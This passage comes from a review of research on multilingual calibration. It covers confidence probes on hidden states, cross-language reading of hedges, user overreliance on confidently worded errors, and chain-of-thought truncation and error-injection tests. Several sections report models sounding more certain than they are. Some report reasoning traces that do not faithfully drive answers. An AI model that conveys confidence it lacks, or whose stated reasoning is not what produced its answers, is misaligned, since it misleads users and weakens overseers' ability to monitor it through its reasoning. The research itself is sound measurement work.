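The probe still ranks answers well in a new language, and so keeps a good AUROC, as long as the direction $v$ separates right from wrong answers in that language too. This separation is less likely if the model represents the new language differently. Calibration also depends on how often the model is right, and the probe keeps the confidence levels it learned in the training language even where accuracy is lower.

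Suppose a probe detects a signal that appears with 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones in both languages. The model gets 50 of 100 questions right in the probe's training language and 20 of 100 in the test language.

| | Training language | Test language |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with the signal | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Wrong answers with the signal | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
| Probe's confidence, with / without the signal | 80% / 20% | 80% / 20% |
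| Actual accuracy, with / without the signal | 80% / 20% | 50% / 6% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.19 |

The signal is equally informative in both languages, but the probe is perfectly calibrated in one and badly overconfident in the other. In this simple case, an experimenter could correct the error knowing only the model's accuracy in each language. The odds of a right answer are 1 to 1 in the training language and 1 to 4 in the test language, so the correction is to divide all the probe's odds by four. A confidence of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, then becomes 50%, or odds of 1 to 1.

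Kyriakou and colleagues give this explanation for their own results, and across all pairs of languages calibration did transfer better when the model's accuracy was similar in both. The French results for Llama on MKQA are a striking exception:

| | French | English | Spanish | Polish | Russian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
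| ECE | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.49 |

Accuracy was only three points lower in Spanish than in French, but ECE was almost five times as high. The change in accuracy alone could have raised ECE by at most 0.06. In Russian, accuracy fell by ten points, but ECE did not rise.

Another possible cause is a constant difference between the hidden states of two languages. If every Spanish state equals the corresponding French one plus a fixed vector $\delta$, the score becomes

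$$v^\top(\bar h + \delta) + b = (v^\top \bar h + b) + v^\top\delta$$

Every score changes by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. But adding 2 to every score turns a confidence of 20% into 65%, and 50% into 88%. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) make the same point about rankings in *Fair Fact-Checking*, their work on judging factual claims.

Kyriakou and colleagues rescaled the hidden states of every language using the average and spread of the French ones, which would have left such a difference in place. Subtracting the Spanish average from the Spanish states would remove a constant difference, and it would require Spanish questions but not their correct answers.

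The training method may also have raised the probe's confidence, even in French. Because right answers were rare, the researchers gave them more weight, in proportion to the ratio of wrong to right answers. For a probability $q$ of being right and a weight $c$, the weighted training loss is lowest when the confidence $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = c\,\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Qwen3's accuracy on MKQA in French was 18%, so $c$ would be about 4.6, and the probe would assign 50% confidence to an answer with an 18% chance of being right. The measured ECE of 0.12 suggests that the effect was weaker in practice, but the effect could still explain why the probe was not better calibrated in its training language.

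### Predicting success on mathematics problems

Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues found a similar split in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026). They tested eight model configurations on 3,000 mathematics problems translated from English into nine languages. Each model tried every problem five times. The probe predicted the share of correct attempts from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

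The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over the nine languages other than English. Each probe was trained on 2,100 problems.

| Training data | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.729 | 0.125 |
| Ten languages, 210 problems each | 0.741 | 0.043 |
| The test language only | 0.758 | 0.031 |

The English probe's AUROC came within 0.03 of that of probes trained in the test language, but its ECE was four times as high. Qwen3-4B solved 72% of the problems in English, 63% in Chinese and 15% in Swahili, so the same confidence could hardly be right in all three. Correcting the English probe with a single curve fitted to all ten languages lowered its ECE only to 0.099, presumably because no single curve suits both Chinese and Swahili. Spreading the training problems over ten languages, without adding examples, worked much better.

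Poor calibration hurts performance when a system uses these predictions to choose between models. In a simulation by Paganelli and colleagues, a system picked the model with the highest predicted chance of success. With English-trained probes, it solved 80.8% of the problems, while always using the strongest model solved 85.9%. The single-curve correction raised the system's score to 85.0%. With probes trained on all ten languages, the system solved 86.6% and cost 13% less than always using the strongest model. Those probes also produced better rankings, so calibration accounts for only part of the gain.

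These confidence probes may mainly detect how hard a problem is. In *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) trained probes on competition problems in 21 languages to predict how often people fail them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the predictions had a rank correlation with true difficulty of 0.82 in the language the probe was trained on and 0.78 in other languages. The formulas are largely the same in every translation, so some of the transfer could come from mathematical notation.

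### Probes for truth and false premises

Other researchers trained probes to judge whether a statement is true, or whether a question rests on a false assumption. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, used question pairs such as "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?" and "When did Google release ChatGPT?" in eight languages. At the layer of Qwen2.5-7B that transferred best, an English-trained probe was 89% accurate in English and 79% in Khmer. Probes trained in Khmer lost less accuracy when tested in other languages. Shifting the test language's hidden states to match the training language's average improved transfer, and a more flexible linear mapping closed most of the remaining gap.

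Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, had much less success. They trained small neural networks to detect wrong answers from a model's internal signals. On questions about capitals, an English-trained detector had an average AUROC of 0.80 in English, but about a third lower in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, which is close to guessing. Detectors trained in each of those languages reached about 0.7, so the internal signals were informative there too, but not in a form that the English detector could use.

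The choice of layer probably explains much of this disagreement. Datta and colleagues used the final layer, where hidden states are more specific to each language. Kyriakou and colleagues found that their probe depended most on the middle layers, and that removing late layers sometimes improved transfer. The difficulty probes for Llama-3.1-8B worked best in their training language at around layer 30 of 32, but transferred best to other languages at around layer 16. Using the later layer to test them in other languages lowered the correlation by 0.18.

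### Whether the model uses the signal

The successful transfers are good evidence that models represent some information about correctness similarly across languages. That information may not be self-knowledge, because a probe could learn to recognise questions about obscure people, which are likely to get wrong answers in any language. The answer does seem to add information beyond the question, since Qwen3's AUROC in French on MKQA rose from 0.73 at the end of the question to 0.82 at the end of the answer.

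A useful check is to train a second predictor on the wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) did this for well-known English truth probes and found that wording predicted truth little better than chance on most of the datasets. Kyriakou and colleagues do not report this check, so it is unclear how much of their probe's success comes from the type of question.

A probe also doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Ahmad and colleagues asked eight models whether claims were true. Outside English, the models' answers had an average AUROC of 0.823, compared with 0.910 for probes trained in each language. For a small Llama model in Arabic, the answers scored 0.523, close to guessing, while the probe reached 0.871.

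The researchers then shifted and rotated the Arabic hidden states at three layers to align them with the English ones, which raised the AUROC of the model's verdicts from 0.523 to 0.841. The alignment adds no information about the particular claim, so the model must already have represented much of what it needed to tell true Arabic claims from false ones, but it couldn't use that information in its verdicts.

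Xiao and colleagues also argue that models underuse such information. When they warned Qwen2.5-7B that a question might rest on a false premise, its success rate on false-premise questions in Vietnamese rose from 20% to 44%. This result is weaker evidence because they scored only questions with false premises, so a warning that made the model more likely to reject the premise of any question would have raised the success rate just as much.

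None of these experiments tested transfer between reasoning languages. Kyriakou and colleagues turned Qwen3's reasoning off. Paganelli and colleagues included gpt-oss-20b, which does reason, but took its hidden states before the reasoning began. At high reasoning effort, their English probe had an average AUROC of 0.60 in other languages, compared with 0.69 for probes trained in those languages. To test the effect of reasoning language directly, an experimenter could keep the questions in one language, train a probe on hidden states from the end of English reasoning traces, and test it on hidden states from the end of Swahili traces.

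## How confidence is put into words in different languages

A confidence probe needs access to a model's hidden states. Most users see only the text, so they have to judge the model's confidence from phrases such as "probably" or "I'm sure". If a phrase suggests a different probability when translated, a model can be equally confident in both languages and still give readers different impressions.

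The 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) used "likely" for probabilities above 66%, and the Chinese edition translated it as 可能. Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation?*, asked students and park visitors in Britain and China what probability each of the IPCC's phrases suggested to them. In both Chinese groups the median for 可能 was 50%, the same as for the phrase meaning "about as likely as not". The Chinese edition also translated "unlikely" as 不可能, which means "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students gave it a probability of zero. British readers' answers also differed from the IPCC's definitions, though generally by less.

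Language models can also interpret an expression of confidence differently depending on its language. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, asked two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, what probabilities 17 of these expressions convey. Most estimates were similar in English and Chinese. However, the median for "highly likely" differed by 10 percentage points in both models, and the median for "we doubt" differed by 65 points in GPT-3.5 and 40 in GPT-4. The differences for "we doubt" may come from the translation, because the common Chinese verb 怀疑 can mean either "doubt" or "suspect".

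### How readers interpret hedges in seven languages

Terranova and colleagues collected readers' interpretations of expressions of confidence in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. They had OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5 mini answer exam questions with different degrees of confidence, and chose 80 answers per language at four levels from "lowest" to "high", which gave 560 expressions. Ten native speakers of each language then used two sliders to mark the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to its answer. About 5,000 judgements remained after the researchers removed readers who failed attention checks.

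They summarised the judgements of each expression with a Beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its average is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and raising both parameters in proportion makes it narrower. If reader $i$ gives the interval from $l_i$ to $u_i$, and $F(x)$ is the share of the distribution below $x$, the fitting looks for the parameters that maximise

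$$\sum_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = F(u_i) - F(l_i)$$

The instructions to readers included the example "I am quite sure the answer is A", with an interval from 60% to 90%. The table shows how much of each of three possible distributions falls inside that interval.

| Distribution | Average | Share between 60% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(3, 1) | 75% | 0.51 |
| Beta(6, 2) | 75% | 0.69 |
| Beta(12, 4) | 75% | 0.85 |

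With one reader, a narrower distribution always scores better, so the search has no natural end. The same is true with ten readers if all their intervals share a common range. The distribution has to be wide only when two readers' intervals do not overlap, because it must then reach both. The fitted spread thus depends more on disagreement between readers, or on where the computer stopped searching, than on how vague each reader found the phrase. The fitted average is more reliable because it stays close to the range the readers share.

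The next table gives the average interval for each language, in percent, over all four levels of confidence.

| Language | Readers kept | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 38.7 | 61.3 |
| French | 10 | 37.2 | 62.5 |
| German | 10 | 36.5 | 60.8 |
| Italian | 10 | 47.2 | 68.8 |
| Hindi | 7 | 39.0 | 68.0 |
| Chinese | 8 | 41.3 | 65.6 |
| Japanese | 9 | 34.3 | 59.9 |

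Terranova and colleagues report that Italian and Hindi readers assigned more confidence to weak expressions than other readers did, while Japanese readers assigned less confidence to strong ones. The effect size, $\varepsilon^2$, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings associated with language, was 0.39 at the lowest confidence level, 0.21 at the low level, 0.14 at the moderate level and 0.36 at the high level. Of the 21 language pairs, ten differed significantly at the lowest level and only two at the moderate level. The results for the low level are unclear because English and German are above Hindi and Italian in the published table but below them in the text.

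Each language had only seven to ten readers, so a single Hindi reader whose ratings were 30 points above everyone else's would raise the Hindi average by more than four points. The attention checks may also have removed some real differences. They excluded anyone who gave a supposedly certain expression a lower bound under 40%, or a supposedly uncertain one an upper bound over 60%. Three of the ten Hindi readers and two of the ten Chinese readers failed. Careless readers would fail these checks, but so would attentive readers who hear less confidence in a strong phrase, and the study was designed to find such differences.

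The expressions were also not translations of each other. GPT-5 mini may have written stronger phrases in Italian when it was supposed to sound unsure, in which case Italian readers might interpret hedges just as English readers do. The study therefore measures the combined effect of how a model hedges in a language and how readers interpret those hedges. To separate the two, an experimenter could have bilingual readers rate matched phrases in both languages.

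Readers of the same language often disagreed. In Japanese, the intervals for a quarter of the expressions fell into two separate groups, compared with 14% in English and 1% in Chinese. One of these Japanese expressions means "I can't assert it, but it may be a". Some readers seem to have taken it to mean almost no confidence and others low to moderate confidence, so no single probability would describe both readings.

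### Calibration of words, numbers and token probabilities

Terranova and colleagues used these ratings to score the hedges that other models produce. For each new hedge, they found the most similar rated expressions and averaged their distributions. When they tested this method on rated expressions, the estimated mean was off by 7.5 percentage points on average. They then tested 23 versions of open models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language. The models had 1 to 32 billion parameters, and each prompt was in the same language as its question.

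Token probability was the best-calibrated signal overall, followed by agreement between repeated samples, then hedges, then stated percentages. The percentages were mostly multiples of five, and some were below 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options. Hedges and percentages aren't quite comparable, because a hedged answer is divided among several confidence bins in proportion to its distribution.

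Asking for a hedge also changed the token probabilities. Their ECE averaged 0.11 when the model only had to choose a letter, and 0.28 when it saw five examples with hedges and had to add one of its own. Some of the gap between internal and stated confidence may therefore come from asking the model to state its confidence.

The order was different when five instruction-tuned models wrote free-form answers to 500 questions per language without seeing the options. The average probability of the answer's tokens, which also reflects how fluent the wording is, had an ECE of 0.54, compared with 0.49 for hedges. Neither was much use for finding errors, with AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.56.

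English had the best average ECE, AUROC, Brier score and accuracy of the seven languages. Its advantage in ECE was statistically significant against every language except French ($q = 0.12$, where values below 0.05 count as significant). Its advantage in AUROC was significant against French, Italian, Japanese and Chinese, but its lead over German and Hindi was not significant.

Part of the advantage in ECE comes from accuracy. In a regression that already included language, model and method, adding accuracy explained a further 13% of the variation in ECE. Language still made a significant difference with accuracy included, most clearly for hedges. That difference could come from readers as much as from models. If Italian readers see more confidence in a hedge than English readers do, an overconfident model gets a worse ECE in Italian, even if it uses equivalent hedges and is right equally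 often in both languages.

Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, avoided the problem of translating hedges by asking for percentages. Seven models answered exam questions in English and 16 African languages, with all instructions in English. In the African languages, stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.56, compared with 0.43 for token probability. In English the two errors were about equal. The difference in the African languages remained on questions where both methods led to the same answer, but it was small on a second test, which asked whether one sentence follows from another.

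The stated percentages also barely separated right answers from wrong ones in the African languages, where AUROC was 0.54, compared with 0.71 in English. Correcting them separately for each language reduced ECE to 0.04 but left AUROC near chance. Low accuracy is probably part of the reason. Most of the AUROC gap disappeared when Grimbly compared the African results with only the hardest English questions, chosen so that accuracy matched. Most of it remained in a comparison using questions of equal difficulty in English, but there the models were still less accurate in the African languages.

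Instruction tuning tends to worsen the calibration of a model's internal confidence, as in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. But in tests by Terranova and colleagues, it improved the calibration of confidence stated in hedges and percentages. They attribute this improvement to tuned models' greater ability to follow instructions and produce the required format, which untuned models often lack. The improvement therefore need not mean that tuned models know themselves better.

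*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a score that compares how decisive a model's answer sounds with the model's internal confidence, whether or not the answer is right. Internal confidence is measured by how rarely the model contradicts the answer when asked again. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, where 0.5 means that the wording is unrelated to the model's confidence, so readers can learn little from their hedges about how stable the answers are. This score, too, needs an estimate of how decisive a phrase sounds to readers, so applying it in Japanese requires Japanese ratings.

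### How often users rely on confident errors

Readers' ratings show how confident a model sounds, but not what people do with its answers. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied both in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama-3.1 models 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Each prompt contained ten sample answers, five worded with certainty and five with uncertainty. Three speakers of each language sorted GPT-4o's expressions of confidence into weak, moderate and strong, and classifiers trained on their decisions sorted those of the Llama models.

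Some phrases with nearly the same meaning ended up in different categories. French speakers rated "Je pense que c'est X" (I think it is X) as moderate, while Japanese speakers rated the similar "Xだと思う" as weak. "It is likely X" was moderate in English, but "Es ist wahrscheinlich X" was weak in German. Speakers of the same language often disagreed, especially in Mandarin, so individual phrases are only rough examples.

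Strong phrases made up 42% of GPT-4o's marked answers in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin, while in Japanese 59% were weak. Rathi and colleagues point out that this broadly matches how linguists describe speakers of these languages. A model that imitates these habits will sound more certain in Mandarin than in Japanese, even if it is equally likely to be right in both.

To see how users respond, the researchers recruited 45 speakers each of French, German and Japanese who also spoke English. They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few weak phrases in it. Each participant saw 30 difficult geography questions in each language, with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "It is most likely", and chose whether to use the answer or look it up themselves. The table combines the results, in percent. "Overreliance risk" is the share of strongly worded answers that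 were wrong, multiplied by the share of strongly worded answers that users relied on.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all answers wrong | 19.0 | 23.7 | 22.2 | 22.9 |
| GPT-4o, strongly worded answers wrong | 11.3 | 16.0 | 15.4 | 14.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, all answers wrong | 33.3 | 42.5 | 65.5 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, strongly worded answers wrong | 35.6 | 42.8 | 66.4 | 53.1 |
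| Users relying on strongly worded answers | 66.3 | 54.5 | 61.9 | 78.9 |
| Overreliance risk, GPT-4o | 7.5 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 11.7 |
| Overreliance risk, Llama-3.1-70B | 23.6 | 23.4 | 41.1 | 41.9 |

Llama-3.1-70B was wrong about as often when it sounded certain as it was overall, so its strong phrases carried almost no information in any of these languages. The differences between languages mostly reflect its accuracy in each. GPT-4o's strong phrases were more informative. In English, its strongly worded answers were wrong 59% as often as its answers overall, compared with 65% to 70% in the other three languages. These ratios are approximate because GPT-4o often left out the phrase it was supposed to add, and the researchers excluded those answers when they analysed the phrases. It included a phrase in only 29% of its English answers but 89% of its French ones.

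For GPT-4o, the risk in Japanese was almost 1.6 times that in English. Its strongly worded answers were wrong 1.3 times as often in Japanese, and users relied on such answers 1.2 times as often, so the model's errors contributed somewhat more to the difference than users' reliance did. Calculating the risk by multiplying these two rates assumes that users can't tell which strongly worded answers are wrong. That is reasonable for questions about obscure capitals but less so for a subject the user knows.

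The reliance rates can't be compared directly across columns either, because the English figure averages all three groups of participants. French bilinguals relied on strong French phrases 12 points less than this average, but Rathi and colleagues found that these participants treated French and English phrases much alike. They were probably more cautious than the other groups in both languages. Comparing the same people in two languages is more informative. German bilinguals relied less on strong phrases in German than in English, while Japanese bilinguals relied more on weak, moderate and strong phrases in Japanese than in English.

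The last result means that GPT-4o's frequent hedging in Japanese protects users less than it might seem to. Rathi and colleagues suggest that people who expect hedges are more likely to discount them. The result also seems to conflict with the ratings from Terranova and colleagues, in which Japanese readers rated strong phrases as less confident, but the two studies used different phrases and asked different questions. A reader can think an AI sounds only fairly sure and still accept its answer, particularly if modest wording is normal in the language. Converting hedges to probabilities therefore can't replace testing what users do with the answers.

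Such tests also need to cover answers with no marker of confidence, which models usually give unless prompted to express their confidence. According to Rathi and colleagues, people tend to rely on these plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones.

### Why consistent wording can still mislead

Suppose a model's internal confidence in an answer is 50% in both English and Italian, and it uses equivalent hedges in the two languages. If English readers take the hedge to mean 50% and Italian readers take it to mean 65%, the Italian readers will overestimate the model's confidence by 15 points. An honesty test that compares internal confidence with the hedge on a single English-based scale would not detect this error. The model would need a weaker phrase in Italian to give both groups the same impression, and its developers would need ratings from Italian readers to choose one.

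A model's internal confidence may itself differ between the two languages. When Yeom and colleagues kept a model's answers fixed and changed only the language of the instruction to judge them, calibration error shifted by up to 0.04. If a model sounds surer in one language, a researcher has to check whether its internal confidence rose, whether it chose a stronger phrase, or whether readers of that language take the phrase to express more confidence. Retraining the model to hedge more would help if it chose a stronger phrase, but could make things worse where its internal confidence is already too low.

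A model that reasons in English and answers in Japanese also has to express in Japanese any doubt in its trace, and it may drop the doubt altogether, as gpt-oss-20b did with the Swahili problem about kittens. None of these studies varied the reasoning language while measuring hedges. Tang and colleagues tested in English whether written reasoning helps GPT-4 choose a suitable phrase for a set of measurements, such as the heights of 20 specimens. The written reasoning significantly improved only one of their four measures of consistency.

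Harris and colleagues recommended that climate reports print numbers next to the words, since numbers need no translation. Adding numbers would also make a model's statements easier to compare across languages, but the percentages that models give when asked were the worst-calibrated signal in tests by Terranova and colleagues. A developer with access to token probabilities could instead correct those using known answers in each language, then calculate the percentage from them.

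## Cutting and corrupting mathematical reasoning in eleven languages

Reading a model's reasoning trace helps a user who doubts an answer only if the user knows the language of the trace and the trace affected the answer. Zhao and colleagues examined both conditions in eight open models. They tried to make the models reason in the language of the question, swapped finished traces between languages, and damaged traces to see whether the answers changed. DeepSeek trained six of the models to imitate R1, starting from Qwen2.5 (R1-Qwen, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters) or Llama 3 (R1-Llama, with 8 or 70 billion). The other two are Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

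### Getting a model to reason in Bengali or Yoruba

Zhao and colleagues define compliance as the share of sentences in a trace that are in the requested language. On MMMLU exam questions, models told to think in Bengali or Yoruba reasoned mostly in English, with compliance of 20% at most. A language prefix raised compliance to 81–97% in Bengali and 73–97% in Yoruba.

Accuracy in Yoruba fell in all eight models, for example from 42% to 20% in Qwen3-14B. In R1-Qwen-7B it fell to 8%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of that model's traces probably never led to a usable answer. In Bengali, accuracy fell in six models but rose by 14 points in Qwen3-32B and by 11 in R1-Llama-70B. These two gains don't fit the trade-off between language control and accuracy that Zhao and colleagues describe.

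The cost also depends on the difficulty of the task, as the Bengali results for R1-Qwen-32B show (in percent).

| Test | Compliance, instruction | Compliance, prefix | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (MGSM) | 78 | 83 | 81 | 83 |
| Exam questions (MMMLU) | 17 | 91 | 54 | 49 |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 1 | 73 | 50 | 15 |

The model followed the instruction on easy maths without losing accuracy, but ignored it on competition problems, where accuracy fell sharply when the prefix forced it to reason in Bengali. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the source of Zhao and colleagues' prefix, reports the same pattern across eleven languages. For the same model, the prefix raised the share of competition traces in the requested language from 46% to 98% and lowered accuracy from 26% to 17%, while accuracy on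 the grade-school problems stayed about the same. Without the prefix, the model reasoned almost entirely in English when told to think in French, and mostly in Chinese when told to think in Japanese.

*Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) concludes from such results that a prompt can get a model to reason in a language only if the model can already sustain reasoning in that language. Training can change this, and *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) cites work that trained a model to reason in German, French, Italian and Spanish with little reported loss. Larger models may also need less forcing to reason in the target language on some tasks. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found that Qwen3-235B-Thinking reasoned entirely in the target language on the INCLUDE test, but mostly in English on competition maths.

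A model that slips into English when it is meant to reason in another language gains from doing so, which can make the other language look better than it is. *ExpLang* (2026) therefore also reports accuracy on only the traces that stayed in the requested language, and accuracy with every other trace counted as an error. Zhao and colleagues made neither correction, and their prefix sometimes failed to keep the model in the requested language. When the models were meant to reason in German on the maths problems, 89% of the sentences in Qwen3-14B's traces were English, and about a third of the sentences in R1-Qwen-32B's were Chinese.

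### Swapping finished traces between languages

Accuracy could be lower in Telugu because the model reasons badly in Telugu, has trouble using a Telugu trace, or misreads the question. To separate these causes, Zhao and colleagues gave R1-Qwen-14B a question in one language with a trace it had written for the same problem in another, and asked it to answer immediately. They used the 250 MGSM problems in eleven languages. The table shows accuracy in percent for traces written with a language prefix.

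| Language of the trace | Chinese question | English question | German question | Swahili question | Telugu question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87 | 87 | 74 | 87 | 87 |
| English | 86 | 86 | 70 | 85 | 85 |
| Swahili | 34 | 33 | 30 | 26 | 28 |
| Telugu | 40 | 41 | 32 | 37 | 38 |

Accuracy on Chinese questions fell from 87% to 40% with Telugu traces, and accuracy on Telugu questions rose from 38% to 87% with Chinese ones. For each trace language, accuracy was nearly the same whatever the language of the question, so it depended mostly on the trace. A finished trace normally contains an answer that the model only has to copy, so the swap mainly measures how often the traces from each language reach the right number.

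The language of the question still made some difference. With Swahili traces, accuracy was 33% on English questions but only 26% on Swahili ones, which Zhao and colleagues describe as an advantage of high-resource languages. The German results don't support that description, because with identical Chinese traces, the model did 13 points worse on German questions than on Swahili or Telugu ones. It also did worse on French questions. Something about the German and French prompts, such as how they ask for the final answer, may have interfered.

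The researchers translated all the traces into English with Google Translate and repeated the swaps, to separate the effect of a trace's language from the effect of its content. They report that Swahili and Telugu traces usually helped more after translation, and suggest that models make better use of English text. Their figures show this improvement only for Swahili, where translation added between zero and three points. Translated Telugu traces did worse than the originals for ten of the eleven question languages, mostly by three or four points. The results show no sign of a large benefit from English, though bad translation could hide a small one.

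Another set of swaps, using traces written under a plain instruction, gives more evidence about the cause of the Telugu problem. When instructed to think in Telugu, R1-Qwen-14B still wrote 85% of the sentences in these traces in English. With these traces swapped in, accuracy ranged from 32% to 39% across the eleven question languages, no better than the 32% to 42% with traces actually written in Telugu. Since the model can reason well in English, it had probably misinterpreted the Telugu questions.

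The ordinary runs, in which the model wrote the trace and the answer together, show the same pattern. Accuracy was 93% with everything in English, 40% for Telugu questions with mostly English reasoning, and 28% for Telugu questions with Telugu reasoning. For this model, reading Telugu questions lowered accuracy far more than reasoning in Telugu did. This agrees with Kang and colleagues, who attribute most of the gap between languages to misunderstood questions. These comparisons all use models that have finished training. *Isolating the Language Shell* (2026) instead varies the language of the reasoning in the training examples while keeping its content fixed, to find out what a model learns from the language itself.

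Zhao and colleagues also measured how far the same problems stayed solved after a swap. If $C$ is the set of problems solved with the original trace and $C'$ the set solved with the substitute, the score is

$$\frac{|C \cap C'|}{|C \cup C'|}$$

The score was higher between Indo-European languages than for other pairs, which the researchers attribute to similar languages producing similar reasoning. But the score also depends on accuracy. If a model solves 87% of problems with one trace and 40% with the other, the score can't exceed 40/87, or 0.46, even when every problem in the smaller set is also in the larger one. The two groups of pairs averaged 0.71 and 0.55 with Swahili and Telugu included, and 0.72 and 0.71 without them, so nearly all of the difference came from these two low-accuracy languages.

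The swaps on competition problems are hard to interpret. In R1-Qwen-7B, the results again depended almost entirely on the source of the trace. In R1-Qwen-32B, English traces gave 52% accuracy on English questions but at most 10% on questions in any other language. The study does not explain this gap, which would also appear if traces had accidentally been paired with the wrong problems.

### Removing a third of the trace or changing one number

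Zhao and colleagues adapted two faithfulness tests from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), which cut short or added mistakes to traces from a 175-billion-parameter model. They applied the tests to MGSM traces written with a language prefix. In the truncation test, they split each trace into three equal parts, removed one, and asked for the answer. In the error injection test, they changed a number in the trace's last sentence.

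The kitten problem from the beginning can illustrate both. Suppose a correct trace works out that Patchy has 3 × 7 = 21 kittens and ends with "7 + 21 + 12 = 40". If the experimenter removes the last third, the model has to do the final addition itself. If the experimenter changes the last sentence to "7 + 21 + 12 = 46", there are three possible outcomes:

- The model answers 46, so it has copied the error.
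- It answers 40, so it has redone the sum, found the right number elsewhere in the trace, or remembered it.
- It gives some other answer, so the change has confused it.

Zhao and colleagues report how much accuracy fell in both tests and, for error injection, how often the model's answer matched the wrong number. They interpret larger effects as a sign of greater faithfulness.

Removing the first third of the trace changed R1-Qwen-32B's accuracy by two points or less in most languages, presumably because the later text repeated whatever the model needed. Removing the last third lowered accuracy by 14 to 35 points, excluding Telugu, for which the published tables disagree about the starting accuracy. A wrong number did far more damage outside English, lowering accuracy by 33 to 67 points. The model often accepted a wrong conclusion, even though it could often work out a missing one.

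### Whether reliance is stronger outside English

According to the study's summary, models rely more on the trace in languages other than English. The clearest evidence comes from R1-Qwen-32B, which copied the wrong number in 12% of English cases and 40% to 61% of cases in the other ten languages. The table gives the copying rates for all eight models, in percent.

| Model | English | Average elsewhere | Range elsewhere |
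|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 46 | 45 | 16–69 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 56 | 59 | 46–71 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 26 | 53 | 28–63 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 12 | 53 | 40–61 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 52 | 49 | 33–65 |
| R1-Llama-70B | 24 | 37 | 7–56 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 6 | 3–10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 6 | 2–20 |

English stands out in only two models, R1-Qwen-14B and R1-Qwen-32B. R1-Llama-8B copied the error slightly more often in English than it did on average in the other languages. In R1-Llama-70B, the exception was Chinese, at 7%. The Qwen3 models rarely copied the error in any language.

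English doesn't consistently stand out in the truncation results either. Without the last third of the trace, R1-Qwen-32B lost 26 points in English, near the middle of its range across languages, while R1-Llama-8B lost 59, more than in any other language. The claim in the summary therefore holds on one test for two of the eight models, and perhaps weakly for a third.

The R1-Qwen results better support a narrower claim, that the larger models became much better at resisting a wrong conclusion in English but improved much less in other languages. From the 7B to the 32B version, the rate of copying the wrong conclusion fell from 56% to 12% in English but only from 59% to 53% in the other languages. Someone who tested only English would conclude that R1-Qwen-32B usually catches errors in its last line, but in Thai it copied 61% of them.

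### Low starting accuracy

R1-Qwen-7B solved about 5% of the Swahili problems and 85% of the English ones before the experimenters changed anything. With the wrong number in its traces, its accuracy fell by 3 points in Swahili and 74 in English. Swahili accuracy could only fall by about 5 points, so the small drop doesn't show that the model ignored its Swahili traces. As a share of starting accuracy, the losses were 58% in Swahili and 87% in English, which is a fairer comparison, though the Swahili figure rests on about a dozen problems.

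The usual remedy is to test only problems the model has already solved, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does. This removes the artefact but creates another in comparisons between languages, because the few problems a model solves in Swahili are probably easy ones. It would be better to use only problems the model solves in every language being compared, though there might be very few of these for a weak model.

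Copying rates avoid part of this difficulty, since a model can copy a wrong number whether or not its original answer was right. But they still require a trace with a clear final step to corrupt. R1-Qwen-1.5B copied the error in only 16% of Thai cases, but it solved 1% of the Thai problems. Many of its Thai traces may have lacked such a step, so the low rate is poor evidence that the model resisted the error.

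### Memorised answers

MGSM is an old and widely available test, so a model might be unaffected by the wrong number because it has memorised the right one. Zhao and colleagues suggest this explanation for the Qwen3 models, but the truncation results count against it. A model that had memorised the answer should still give it when part of the trace is removed, yet removing any third, even the first, lowered these models' scores by 25 to 77 points.

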